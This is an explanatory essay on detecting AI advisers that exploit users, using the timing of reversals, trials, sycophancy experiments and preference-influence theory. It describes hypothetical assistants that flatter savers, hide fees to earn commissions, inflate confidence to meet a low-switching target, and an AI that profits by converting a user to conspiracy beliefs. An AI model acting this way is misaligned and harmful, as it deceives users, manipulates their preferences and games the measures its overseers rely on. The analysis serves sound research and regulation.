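Suppose the assistant's flattery makes 200 of a thousand savers overvalue their plans by £80, and this overvaluation halves every week. Each of the 200 would actually be better off in the other plan, by amounts spread evenly between £0 and £80. They switch once that advantage exceeds the remaining overvaluation. By the end of the first week, the overvaluation has fallen to £40, so the 100 savers who would gain more than £40 have switched. Another 50 switch in the second week and 25 in the third. If nobody else switches, the hazard (the share of remaining savers who switch each week) falls from 10% to 5.6% and then to 2.9%.

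Fading pressure therefore produces an early peak in reversals, but not always in the first week. If the other plan's advantage were spread between £0 and £40, nobody would switch until the second week. A researcher needs to know roughly how quickly pressure fades before she can say what counts as early.

Learning makes reversals peak when results arrive. Suppose 150 savers have unsuitable plans, each monthly statement alerts half of those who haven't yet noticed the problem, and 80% of those alerted switch. Then 60 switch after the first statement, 30 after the second and 15 after the third. The hazard is zero between statements and falls from one statement to the next, because a smaller share of the remaining savers still have a problem to discover.

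Changed circumstances should produce a roughly steady hazard, meaning the chance that a saver who hasn't yet switched plans will switch in a given week. A saver is about as likely to lose her job in the third week after choosing a plan as in the tenth. If 5% of savers switch within 90 days because their circumstances changed, the hazard is about 0.4% a week. It may rise at particular times of year, for example if many firms cut jobs in January.

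When savers discover a deception, their switches should cluster after the disclosure. Suppose a newspaper reports on 1 June that the assistant earns commissions. Savers who joined in March and savers who joined in May will both leave in June. A researcher should therefore plot switches by calendar date as well as by time since the decision. A cluster in June wouldn't prove that the assistant exploited the people who left, since savers it never influenced also leave when they learn about a commission.

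### Learning about a job

Economists use the same reasoning to explain why people leave jobs. In Boyan Jovanovic's 1979 matching model, the worker and employer learn how good the match is only as the work goes on.

Suppose that half of all jobs suit the people who take them. In a suitable job, 80% of months go well, and in an unsuitable one only 20% do. A worker quits when she thinks there is less than a 10% chance that the job suits her. One bad month lowers her estimate from 50% to 20%, so she stays. When bad months outnumber good ones by two, it falls to about 6%, and she leaves. Nobody can quit in the first month, but 34% of workers quit in the second. The next workers quit in the fourth month, when 16% of those remaining leave, and then in the sixth, when 8% do. The hazard rises at first because workers need time to gather evidence, and then falls because most of those who remain are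 in jobs that suit them.

Real jobs show a similar pattern. In *The Analysis of Interfirm Worker Mobility*, Farber (1994) used a long-term survey that followed young Americans to calculate the monthly hazard of a job ending. The hazard rose to a peak at three months and then declined. Most earlier studies found only a decline because they used annual data, which hid the peak within the first year's total. A researcher who counted savers' switches by quarter could likewise miss a burst in the first fortnight.

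Farber considers the peak consistent with models in which nobody can tell in advance how good a match will be. But it doesn't prove that people are learning, because jobs also end when employers dismiss people, and trial periods or temporary contracts of about three months could produce a peak there too.

### Regret over 14 years

Regret about sterilisation builds up much more slowly. *Poststerilization regret* (Hillis, Marchbanks and colleagues, 1999) used data on 11,232 women in the US Collaborative Review of Sterilization (CREST) who had the operation between 1978 and 1987. Interviewers asked whether each woman still thought that sterilisation had been a good choice for her, and a negative answer counted as regret (*Young age a factor in sterilization regret*, Contraceptive Technology Update, 1999). The figures therefore measure a stated judgment, and few of these women had the operation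 undone.

Within 14 years, 20.3% of women who were 30 or younger at the operation expressed regret, compared with 5.9% of older women. If the hazard had been constant, it would have been about 1.6% a year for the younger women and 0.4% for the older ones.

Two other CREST reports suggest that regret accumulated fairly steadily. According to *Regret after decision to have a tubal sterilization* (1985), 2.0% of 5,022 women regretted the operation after one year and 2.7% after two. AAFP's *Tips from Other Journals* gives a five-year figure of 7.0%, from a study of women who had the operation later. The two-year and five-year figures both average about 1.4% per year. The comparison is rough because the groups differ, and because the early figures may count only women who felt regret at that time. But there is no sign that most regret came soon after the operation, as it would if women had chosen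 under an influence that wore off within months.

The reasons women gave also suggest that later events led to regret. Among younger women, the most common reason was a change in how many children they wanted. Herbert Peterson, a co-author of the 1999 study, told Contraceptive Technology Update that women who are sterilized young are more likely to be of childbearing age when they remarry. *Sterilization* (Cullins, 2008), a review for clinicians, links regret to unforeseen events such as a new marriage or the death of a child.

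But Cullins also reports that regret is more common among women who chose sterilisation under pressure from a partner or a health care provider. A husband might push his wife into the operation when she is 26. If they divorce when she is 33 and she wants a child with someone else at 35, her regret appears nine years after the pressure, so its timing suggests that the new relationship caused it rather than the pressure.

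CREST data can also partly test whether the setting of the decision mattered. If the strain of childbirth pushed women into hasty choices, those who had the operation straight after giving birth should have regretted it more than those who waited some months. Among women aged 30 or younger, Hillis and colleagues found that 14-year regret was 20.3% when the operation followed a caesarean and 23.7% when it followed a vaginal delivery. It was 22.3% for women who had the operation later, but within a year of their youngest child's birth. These figures are too close to suggest that having the operation straight after delivery made the difference. Regret was lower when the youngest child was older, at 16.2% for a child aged two to three and 8.3% for one aged eight or more.

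Choice noise could also account for some of the steady accumulation. A cumulative figure counts every woman who has ever answered "no", including those who later say they are content. Suppose nobody's view changes, but each woman has a 1.5% chance of answering "no" at any interview. After five interviews, about 7% will have done so at least once. To separate this from lasting regret, a researcher would need to know how many women repeated the answer at the next interview.

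### How long AI persuasion lasts

How quickly an AI's persuasion fades determines when the savers' early peak should come. Costello, Pennycook and Rand reported an early result in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (2024). More recent experiments have measured how much of the effect on political attitudes persists.

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), British adults discussed political issues with language models that tried to persuade them. One month later, 36% of the immediate persuasive effect remained in one set of conversations with GPT-4o and 42% in another. Both remaining effects were statistically significant (p < 0.001), but the main text gives no confidence intervals.

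*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) has the longest follow-up so far. Participants rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100 before and after a text conversation with an AI or a human persuader. A comparison group chatted with an AI about something non-political. In September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations, 2,782 people rated the policies again.

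| Persuader | Effect straight after the conversation | Effect 5 to 10 months later | 95% interval for the later effect | Share remaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 12.9 points | 1.9 points | 0.4 to 3.3 | 14% |
| Human | 7.3 points | 0.4 points | −1.1 to 1.9 | 5% |

The 14% estimate is imprecise. Even if we treat the immediate effect as exact, the interval for the later effect means that between 3% and 26% of the AI's influence remained.

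Persuasion also seems to fade quickly at first and then more slowly. If an effect shrank to 40% of its size every month, only 1% would remain after five months and almost nothing after ten. The second study found more of the effect remaining after a typical gap of ten months, although it used different models and participants. This suggests that many of the savers' reversals due to fading would come in the first month or two, and a few much later.

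These reversals would occur whether or not the persuasion was fair. Suppose a thousand people's ratings of a policy follow a bell curve with an average of 45 and a standard deviation of 25. About 420 of them rate it above the midpoint of 50. If a conversation raises every rating by 12.9 points, that number rises to about 625. When only 1.9 points of the effect remain, it falls to about 450. Roughly 175 people have crossed the midpoint and returned, and the calculation is the same whether the AI gave accurate, relevant reasons or made things up.

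Timing would still be useful if unfair persuasion faded faster than fair persuasion. Earlier research gives some reason to expect this, since it suggests that people hold a new attitude less firmly when they haven't thought it through. Hackenburg and colleagues thought the AI's influence might fade faster than that of human persuaders, because it wrote long messages almost instantly and so may have left people little opportunity to find objections. They found no sign of this. The AI retained at least as large a share of its effect as the humans did, though the human share is too uncertain for a close comparison. A more direct test would compare how long people keep attitudes formed from accurate and inaccurate claims. In the original conversations, the two kinds of claim were about equally persuasive.

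People also don't always undo an action when the attitude behind it fades. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) reports that conversations with an AI increased the signing of a real petition by more than 10 percentage points. The conversations that changed attitudes most were not generally the ones that changed behaviour most. Someone may sign a petition, lose interest in the cause within a month and never think of withdrawing her name. When attitudes fade, then, many people may say they would now choose differently, but few may try to reverse their decision.

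### Deadlines and cooling-off periods

Cancellation rules also affect the timing of reversals. A *cooling-off period* is a time after a purchase when the buyer can withdraw without penalty. Suppose savers can leave a plan free for 14 days, after which leaving costs £100. Many who are thinking of leaving will do so just before the deadline, and the hazard will drop on day 15. The fee causes this pattern, which can be mistaken for the effect of pressure that lasted two weeks.

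Deadlines can raise the hazard even when people have no bias. Suppose a saver has decided to leave her plan and has four days to fill in the form. The benefit of doing it on a given day, minus the trouble, is equally likely to be anything from −£10 to £10, depending on how busy she is. On the last day, she fills in the form if the net benefit is above zero, which has a 50% chance. Waiting for the last day is therefore worth £2.50 to her on average, so on the third day she acts only if the net benefit is above £2.50. Working backwards gives hazards of 26%, 30%, 38% and 50% for the four days. The hazard rises because waiting is worth less as the deadline approaches, even though she is equally willing to leave on each day.

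Heidhues and Strack (2021), in *Identifying Present Bias from the Timing of Choices*, prove a general version of this result. In their model, a person can complete a task at any time before a deadline, and her net benefit each day is drawn independently from the same distribution. She may be biased toward the present, and so put off unpleasant tasks. Whether or not she has this bias, her chance of completing the task on a given day, if she hasn't already, rises as the deadline approaches.

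They then show that this makes the bias impossible to identify from completion times alone. For any hazards that rise or stay level, and any degree of present bias, some distribution of daily benefits would lead a person with that bias to produce exactly those hazards, whether she fully foresees her future bias or doesn't foresee it at all. A burst of last-minute cancellations could therefore come from procrastinators or from patient people waiting for a convenient day. As with the revised choices that Strack and Taubinsky studied, the obstacle is that researchers see what people did but not what it was worth to them.

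The theorem concerns time preferences rather than exploitation, and it doesn't cover a falling hazard. If the savers' hazard falls, at least one of the model's assumptions is wrong, perhaps because flattery is fading or savers are learning.

A provider can test whether a deadline causes a peak in withdrawals by randomly giving some savers 14 days to withdraw and others 28. If withdrawals peak in the second week for the 14-day group and in the fourth week for the 28-day group, the deadline is probably responsible.

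A waiting period before a decision has a different effect, because people whose enthusiasm fades never make the decision and so have nothing to reverse. American patients with publicly funded insurance, for example, must sign a consent form at least 30 days before a sterilisation. A low rate of early regret after such a wait wouldn't show that nobody had pressured the patients, since some of those under pressure may have withdrawn. Waiting also doesn't correct a false belief. Chiang and colleagues cite a study in which 34% of people who had reviewed the form still thought the operation was reversible. They also criticise the waiting period for limiting when low-income patients can have the operation.

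### When a mixed group looks like fading flattery

A group's hazard can fall even if no individual's does. Suppose half of a thousand savers are restless and have a constant 10% chance of switching each week, while the other half are settled and have a constant 1% chance.

| Week | Restless savers remaining | Settled savers remaining | Hazard for the whole group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500 | 500 | 5.5% |
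| 5 | 328 | 480 | 4.7% |
| 13 | 141 | 443 | 3.2% |
| 27 | 32 | 385 | 1.7% |

By the 27th week, the hazard has fallen by more than two-thirds because most of the restless savers have gone. A critic who saw only the last column could mistake the drop for the effect of flattery wearing off.

One remedy is to divide people by how often they switched in the past. In a sample of more than 14,000 full-time jobs, Farber found that workers who had changed jobs often before were much more likely to leave the next one. These differences between workers were very important, and so was time spent in the current job. Mixing people with constant hazards can only make a group's hazard fall, so it can't explain the rise over the first three months. Something must change as workers spend time in the job, as it does when they learn.

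The same problem can distort a randomised trial. Suppose the savers in the table use an unbiased adviser, while a similar group uses the suspect assistant, which doubles everyone's weekly chance of switching, to 20% for restless savers and 2% for settled ones. In the first week, the hazards are 11% with the assistant and 5.5% with the adviser. By the 13th, they are about 3.4% and 3.2%, so the assistant's effect seems to have nearly vanished, although it still doubles each person's risk. This happens because more of the assistant's restless savers have already switched, so the savers left in the two groups are no longer alike. The researcher should also compare the total share who have switched since the start, which after 12 weeks is 57% with the assistant and 42% with the adviser.

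### Timing with a comparison arm

Once there is a comparison arm, a researcher can see when the excess reversals occur. This removes much of the ambiguity, because changed circumstances, deadlines and the initial mix of savers should be the same in both arms. Suppose the trial with 240 and 180 switches produced these dates, and that every saver's first statement arrived on day 31:

| Days since choosing | Suspect assistant | Unbiased adviser | Difference | Running total |
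|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–10 | 75 | 15 | 60 | 60 |
| 11–30 | 45 | 35 | 10 | 70 |
| 31–60 | 75 | 75 | 0 | 70 |
| 61–90 | 45 | 55 | −10 | 60 |

Both arms have many switches after the first statement, so that peak alone is not evidence against the assistant. Almost all of the excess comes in the first ten days, before savers could have learned anything from a statement, which fits pressure that wore off quickly. The total excess peaks at 70 and then falls to 60, possibly because the assistant caused some savers to leave in the first month instead of the third.

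If the excess had instead appeared after day 31, savers would probably have learned something from the statement that the assistant hadn't told them. The researcher could check by randomly assigning savers in each arm to receive their first statement on day 20 or day 40. If the excess moved with the statement, she would know that the statement's contents mattered and could look for what the assistant had left out. The dates wouldn't show whether the omission was deliberate or favoured the plans that paid a commission.

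An excess of reversals in the first ten days would not show that the pressure was unfair either, since the effect of an honest adviser's enthusiasm can fade just as quickly. To rule out this explanation, the researcher would need to compare the suspect assistant with an adviser who is equally warm and enthusiastic but gives only relevant and accurate reasons.

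## What goes wrong when a change of mind is misread?

A regulator often has to act before anyone has compared the suspect assistant with an honest adviser who is equally warm. It can then raise a *false alarm*, by treating ordinary changes of mind as proof of exploitation, or make a *miss*, by clearing an adviser whose exploited clients never reverse their decisions. Reducing one error usually increases the other. If the regulator investigates every assistant whose users switch more often than average, it will catch more exploiters but also accuse more honest advisers.

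### When honest advice looks like exploitation

An adviser who tells savers to check their first statement can cause more reversals than one who doesn't, so a regulator who looks only at the number of reversals may suspect the better adviser. The people she advises may suspect her too. Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, randomly assigned 200 people to discuss policy questions, such as a four-day working week, with one of four versions of GPT-5.4-mini. One version was told to put accuracy ahead of agreement, two were told to agree with the user, and one had no special instructions. In a separate test, a simulated user repeatedly challenged the model's answers. The accuracy-first version ended with the right answer 82% of the time, compared with 60% for the version with no special instructions.

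Yet people trusted the accuracy-first version less, at 3.73 out of 5 compared with 4.26. Their confidence in their own opinions fell in 13.9% of discussions with it and 3.6% of discussions with the ordinary version, although they changed their opinions about equally often with both. A researcher who took falling confidence as a warning sign would suspect the more accurate version. The confidence result is tentative because the overall difference between the four versions narrowly missed significance after correction for the number of outcomes tested (p = 0.056). The instructions also affected the model's tone, so people may have disliked its manner rather than its disagreement.

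Users can also accuse the wrong assistant of bias. *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"* (Hedrih, 2026) describes three experiments in which participants saw flattering chatbots as unbiased and disagreeable ones as highly biased.

False alarms also affect the people who changed their minds. Suppose a saver moves her money after having a child, and a regulator tells her that the assistant manipulated her into her first plan. If this is untrue, she may doubt her own judgment, including her sensible decision to switch. Others may also use such a claim against someone who has changed their mind. Parents who dislike their daughter's new career could say that a chatbot talked her into it, and treat her reasons as not her own.

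Warnings lose credibility if most of them are wrong. If a regulator warns people about 50 assistants and only 10 of them exploit anyone, people who ignore the warnings will be right four times out of five. Those who believe the warnings may become too suspicious of honest assistants, as some participants seem to have done after Smith and colleagues told them about one AI's hidden incentive.

### Why exploited people may never reverse

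People may come to like what they chose. In *Postdecision Changes in the Desirability of Alternatives* (1956), Brehm had women rate household products, choose one of two to keep, and rate the products again. They tended to rate the chosen product higher than before and the rejected one lower. Psychologists took this as evidence of self-justification.

Chen and Risen pointed out in *How Choice Affects and Reflects Preferences* (2010) that noisy ratings can produce the same result. Suppose a woman slightly prefers the toaster to the radio but happens to rate them equally at first. She will probably choose the toaster, and her second ratings will probably favour it, even if her preferences never changed. A 2021 meta-analysis by Enisman, Shpitzer and Kleiman found that choosing still changed preferences in experiments designed to avoid this problem. So a saver may grow fonder of a plan that the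 assistant flattered them into choosing, even without further flattery.

Other people stay because leaving takes effort or because they have forgotten that they are paying. Einav, Klopack and Mahoney (2025), in *Selling Subscriptions*, studied customers whose bank had replaced their payment card, which ends a subscription unless the customer supplies the new card details. Harford (2023), in *Netflix and bill*, reports from an earlier version of the study that cancellations of ten popular services rose from 2% in a typical month to at least 8% in a month when the card changed. Einav and colleagues estimate that the obstacles to cancelling roughly double sellers' revenue from a given group of subscribers.

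The 8% is an imperfect measure of how many people wanted to leave. A person who does nothing usually keeps the subscription, but she loses it when her card changes, so some people who valued the service may simply not have bothered to renew. Strulov-Shlain notes in *Discussion*, slides about the study, that the right remedy depends on why people don't cancel. An easier cancellation page helps people who find cancelling difficult, but not those who have forgotten the subscription.

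Some companies make subscriptions easy to start but hard to cancel. *Dark Patterns at Scale* (Mathur, 2019) found such subscriptions on 31 of about 11,000 shopping websites. This is under 0.3%, but many shops don't sell subscriptions, so the practice may be much more common among those that do. *Staying at the Roach Motel* (2023) cites a comparison of four major streaming services that found manipulative cancellation designs at all except Netflix.

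### Do agreeable answers make people surer?

The adviser's influence can also continue after the decision. If a saver doubts her choice and asks the assistant whether she chose well, an agreeable answer may settle her doubts. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments on the effect of such answers, with 2,405 people (two of the experiments were already in the 2025 preprint). In one experiment, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their lives with an AI that either affirmed what they had done or disapproved of it.

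People who talked to the affirming AI rated themselves about one point (25%) more "in the right" on a seven-point scale. They were also about 10% less willing to apologise or make amends. In the other two experiments, which used imagined conflicts, participants who read an affirming reply rated themselves 62% and 43% more in the right. People also trusted the affirming AI more and were more willing to use it again, so they would probably return to the adviser least likely to change their minds.

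But Cheng and colleagues didn't include a neutral group, because they found that people often took neutral replies as approval. The disapproving AI may therefore have caused part of the difference by making people less sure of themselves. Nobody had established who was right in the real conflicts, so some people may also have had good reason to feel confident.

In *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, Batista and Griffiths (2026) asked 557 people to work out a rule for sets of three numbers, starting from the example 2-4-6. The rule was that all three numbers must be even. After each guess, a chatbot built on GPT-5.1 supplied another example. If someone guessed "goes up by two", the example 8-10-12 would seem to confirm the guess, although it also fits the real rule.

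With the ordinary chatbot, 5.9% of people found the rule, but average confidence rose by 5.4 points out of 100. When the examples were random sets of even numbers, 29.5% found the rule and average confidence fell by 56.8 points. Most people in both groups were wrong, so the loss of confidence was appropriate. An adviser judged by how sure people feel would therefore score worse for giving them better evidence.

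Batista and Griffiths also show that this can happen to someone who reasons perfectly from a false assumption. Suppose a user picks a guess in proportion to how likely she thinks each rule is, and the chatbot then chooses an example that fits her guess. If she assumes that the example came from the true rule, then on average:

E[p(h | d₀, d₁)] = p(h | d₀)

Here h is any possible rule, d₀ is what she knew before, and d₁ is the new example. Across many users, the average belief in each rule stays the same, so the group gets no closer to the truth. Yet each user becomes surer of her own guess as she sees more examples.

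Augenblick and Rabin's test of belief movement would not detect the problem, however many people took part. The examples are exactly what each user would expect to see if her guess were true, so her beliefs move no more than her growing certainty justifies.

Agreeable advice can still be useful. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, had 1,500 people make decisions such as dividing money between investments or giving some to a stranger. Participants said which way they were leaning, and the researchers then randomly assigned them to talk to an ordinary AI, a more agreeable one or none. The ordinary AI gave 63% more arguments for people's first leanings than against them. Even so, it brought the choices of people with opposite leanings 0.22 standard deviations closer together than having no conversation did. Where a decision had a right answer, accuracy rose by 0.12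 standard deviations and confidence by 0.14. The more agreeable AI moderated choices less, and choices made after talking to it did not differ significantly from those made without AI.

Useful information can make people more confident, so greater confidence alone is not a sign of exploitation. A researcher needs to check whether people also became more accurate or, if there is no right answer, whether they learned the main arguments against their choice.

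### When a low reversal rate becomes the target

Suppose a regulator tells AI developers to reduce the share of savers who switch plans. One developer's savings assistant, like the error-prone adviser described earlier, recommends unsuitable plans to 300 of a thousand savers. Its reversal rate is 24%, and half of the switches have unrelated causes. The table shows four ways the developer could reduce the rate to 18%. The last column excludes people who leave an unsuitable plan for an unrelated reason.

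| What the developer changes | Reversal rate | Savers still in unsuitable plans |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 24% | 180 |
| Recommends unsuitable plans half as often | 18% | 90 |
| Makes savers so confident that only 40% of those who notice a problem switch, instead of 80% | 18% | 240 |
| Hides the fees, so only a quarter of savers with unsuitable plans notice, instead of half | 18% | 240 |
| Adds cancellation steps that stop a quarter of all switches | 18% | 210 |

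Only the first change helps savers, but all four meet the target. The developer may make a harmful change without intending to. Training the assistant to reduce switching can reinforce overconfident answers, because fewer people switch after hearing them.

Making it hard to leave can also change how people feel about their choice, so counting those who say they would now choose differently doesn't solve the problem. In *Decisions and Revisions* (2002), Gilbert and Ebert let photography students keep one of two prints they had made. Students who couldn't exchange their print ended up liking it more than students who could. Stopping savers from leaving a bad plan might likewise make some of them happier with it.

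The regulator would get a better measure by choosing some savers at random, showing them the fees on every plan and letting them switch for free with one click. Hidden fees and cancellation steps would no longer lower the rate. Inflated confidence could still lower it, so the regulator should also compare these savers' final plans with those of people who received the same information but never talked to the assistant.

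### Whose judgment should count?

A low reversal rate is a sign of good advice only if people's later judgment is a good guide to what was best for them. In *Nudge* (2008), Thaler and Sunstein defend *nudges*, such as automatic enrolment in a pension, which steer people without forbidding any option. They say a nudge should make people better off "as judged by themselves". One natural reading is that a person's later self should judge whether she is better off, because she knows how things turned out.

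Sugden (2017) objects that Thaler and Sunstein switch between two interpretations of the phrase, and that their case would be weaker if they kept to either one. According to *Sugden v. Sunstein on Nudging, Round 3* (2019), a summary of his reply, the problem is that some preferences depend on the context in which people choose, so we can't use those preferences to decide which context to put people in.

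Sunstein (2017), in *Better Off, As Judged By Themselves*, accepts part of this. He thinks the standard works when people already know what they want, or when they need help with self-control, but it may not give a single answer when the nudge itself creates the preference. Collins (2018), in *Nudging and the problem of context dependent preferences*, quotes Sunstein's hypothetical example of Mary, whose employer automatically enrols her in a cheap health plan with limited cover. She prefers it and has no interest in switching. If she would have been just as happy had she been enrolled in an expensive plan, her satisfaction doesn't show which plan is better for her.

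The philosopher L. A. Paul raises a related difficulty about *transformative experiences*. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience*, these teach a person something she could not otherwise have known and change what she cares about most. Falling in love for the first time is one example. A woman may be glad she had a child partly because motherhood has changed what she values. She might have been just as glad if she had remained childless. Paul and Sunstein (2025) agree in *As Judged by Themselves* that the standard can fail to settle such choices, because people might be happy either way.

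Jon Elster's *Sour Grapes* (1983) describes *adaptive preferences*, which people form by giving up on what they can't have. In the fable behind the title, a fox can't reach some grapes and decides they are sour. A saver who can't afford the exit fee on her plan may likewise decide she never wanted another one, in which case the fee would have caused her contentment.

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) shows what this could mean for AI training. In its example, an AI can turn a man named Bob into a conspiracy theorist. Bob scores being shown conspiracy theories at −100 before he is converted and +100 afterward. If he scores each step according to his views at the time, three steps give −100 + 100 + 100 = 100, so a system that plans at least three steps ahead gets a higher total by converting him. If the converted Bob scores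 every step, converting him raises the total after a single step. Carroll and colleagues warn that relying on a person's final views gives the AI "carte blanche" to influence people.

Relying on a person's original preferences has problems too. If Bob starts out as a conspiracy theorist, an AI that serves those preferences will keep him one, even if he would otherwise have changed his mind.

Another approach is to compare Bob's preferences with how they would have developed if the AI had done nothing. In Carroll and colleagues' definition, an AI influences someone's preferences if:

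P(ξ | π) ≠ P(ξ | π₀)

Here ξ is the path of the person's preferences over time, π is the AI's behaviour and π₀ is doing nothing. This baseline allows for ordinary growth and changes of taste. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022) applies a similar idea to recommender systems. In simulations, penalising a system for causing unwanted changes in users' preferences kept the changes closer to those the researchers had defined as safe.

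But a baseline without the AI has the same weakness as a comparison arm without advice. Part of a tutor's job is to change what students care about. Carroll and colleagues also consider a stricter rule, which permits influence only if every version of the person that the AI could bring about would find the result at least as good as inaction. In Bob's case, only inaction passes. They compare eight standards and conclude that each either risks harmful influence or is too cautious to be practical.

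For many decisions, the disagreement makes little practical difference. A saver usually wants to know about a plan's fees both before and after choosing it, so her later judgment is good evidence about whether the assistant should have mentioned them. Her later judgment is much weaker evidence about whether she should have had a child or become a doctor, because the choice itself may produce either approval or regret. A researcher should therefore give more weight in those cases to how the adviser influenced her.

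### How much evidence is enough?

Sunstein (2020), in *Behavioral Welfare Economics*, proposes that regulators start with a presumption in favour of respecting people's choices. How much evidence they need before acting against an adviser should depend on the costs of a false alarm and a miss. Suppose p is the probability that an assistant exploits people, B is the benefit of acting if it does, and C is the cost of acting if it doesn't. Acting is worthwhile on average if pB is greater than (1 − p)C, or equivalently if:

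p > C / (B + C)

The ratios below are invented, but they show why different actions need different amounts of evidence.

| Action | Cost if the adviser is honest, relative to the benefit if it isn't | Probability needed |
|---|---|---|
| Open a confidential investigation | 1 to 6 | 14% |
| Warn users publicly | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| Impose a large penalty | 9 to 1 | 90% |

A mistaken investigation wastes some time, and a mistaken warning drives people away from good advice. A mistaken penalty could close an honest company and deter its competitors from encouraging customers to review their decisions. But a reminder to check the fees is so little trouble that a provider could send it to everyone, without any evidence of exploitation.

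To see how well an excess of reversals indicates exploitation, suppose that 100 of 1,000 assistants exploit people, half of them by provoking reversals and half by preventing them. A trial with an 80% chance of detecting an excess would flag 40 of these 100 assistants. Suppose also that 180 of the 900 honest assistants cause extra reversals for innocent reasons, such as encouraging review or making more mistakes. The trial would flag 144 of these 180, plus about 18 of the other 720 by chance.

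Only 40 of the 202 flagged assistants exploit people, or about 20%. That is enough to justify an investigation but not a warning or a penalty. Suppose investigators then check which assistants omit fees mainly on plans that pay them a commission, and find that 60% of the exploiters and 4% of the honest assistants do. They would identify 24 exploiters and about six honest assistants, so an assistant that shows this pattern has a 79% chance of being an exploiter. The regulator could then warn users, but it would need more evidence, such as internal instructions to hide the fees, before imposing a large penalty.

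These results depend on the initial guess that 10% of assistants exploit people, and expert opinion may be a poor basis for such a guess. When Conlon and Schwardmann asked 249 researchers to predict the results of their experiment, 82.3% expected the AI to push people further toward their first leanings, but it did the opposite. Auditing a random sample of assistants would give a better estimate.

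The audits should include assistants with ordinary or low reversal rates. In the example, the trial misses more exploiters than it flags. Of the 798 assistants it doesn't flag, 60 exploit people, so a clean result lowers the probability that an assistant exploits people only from 10% to 7.5%.
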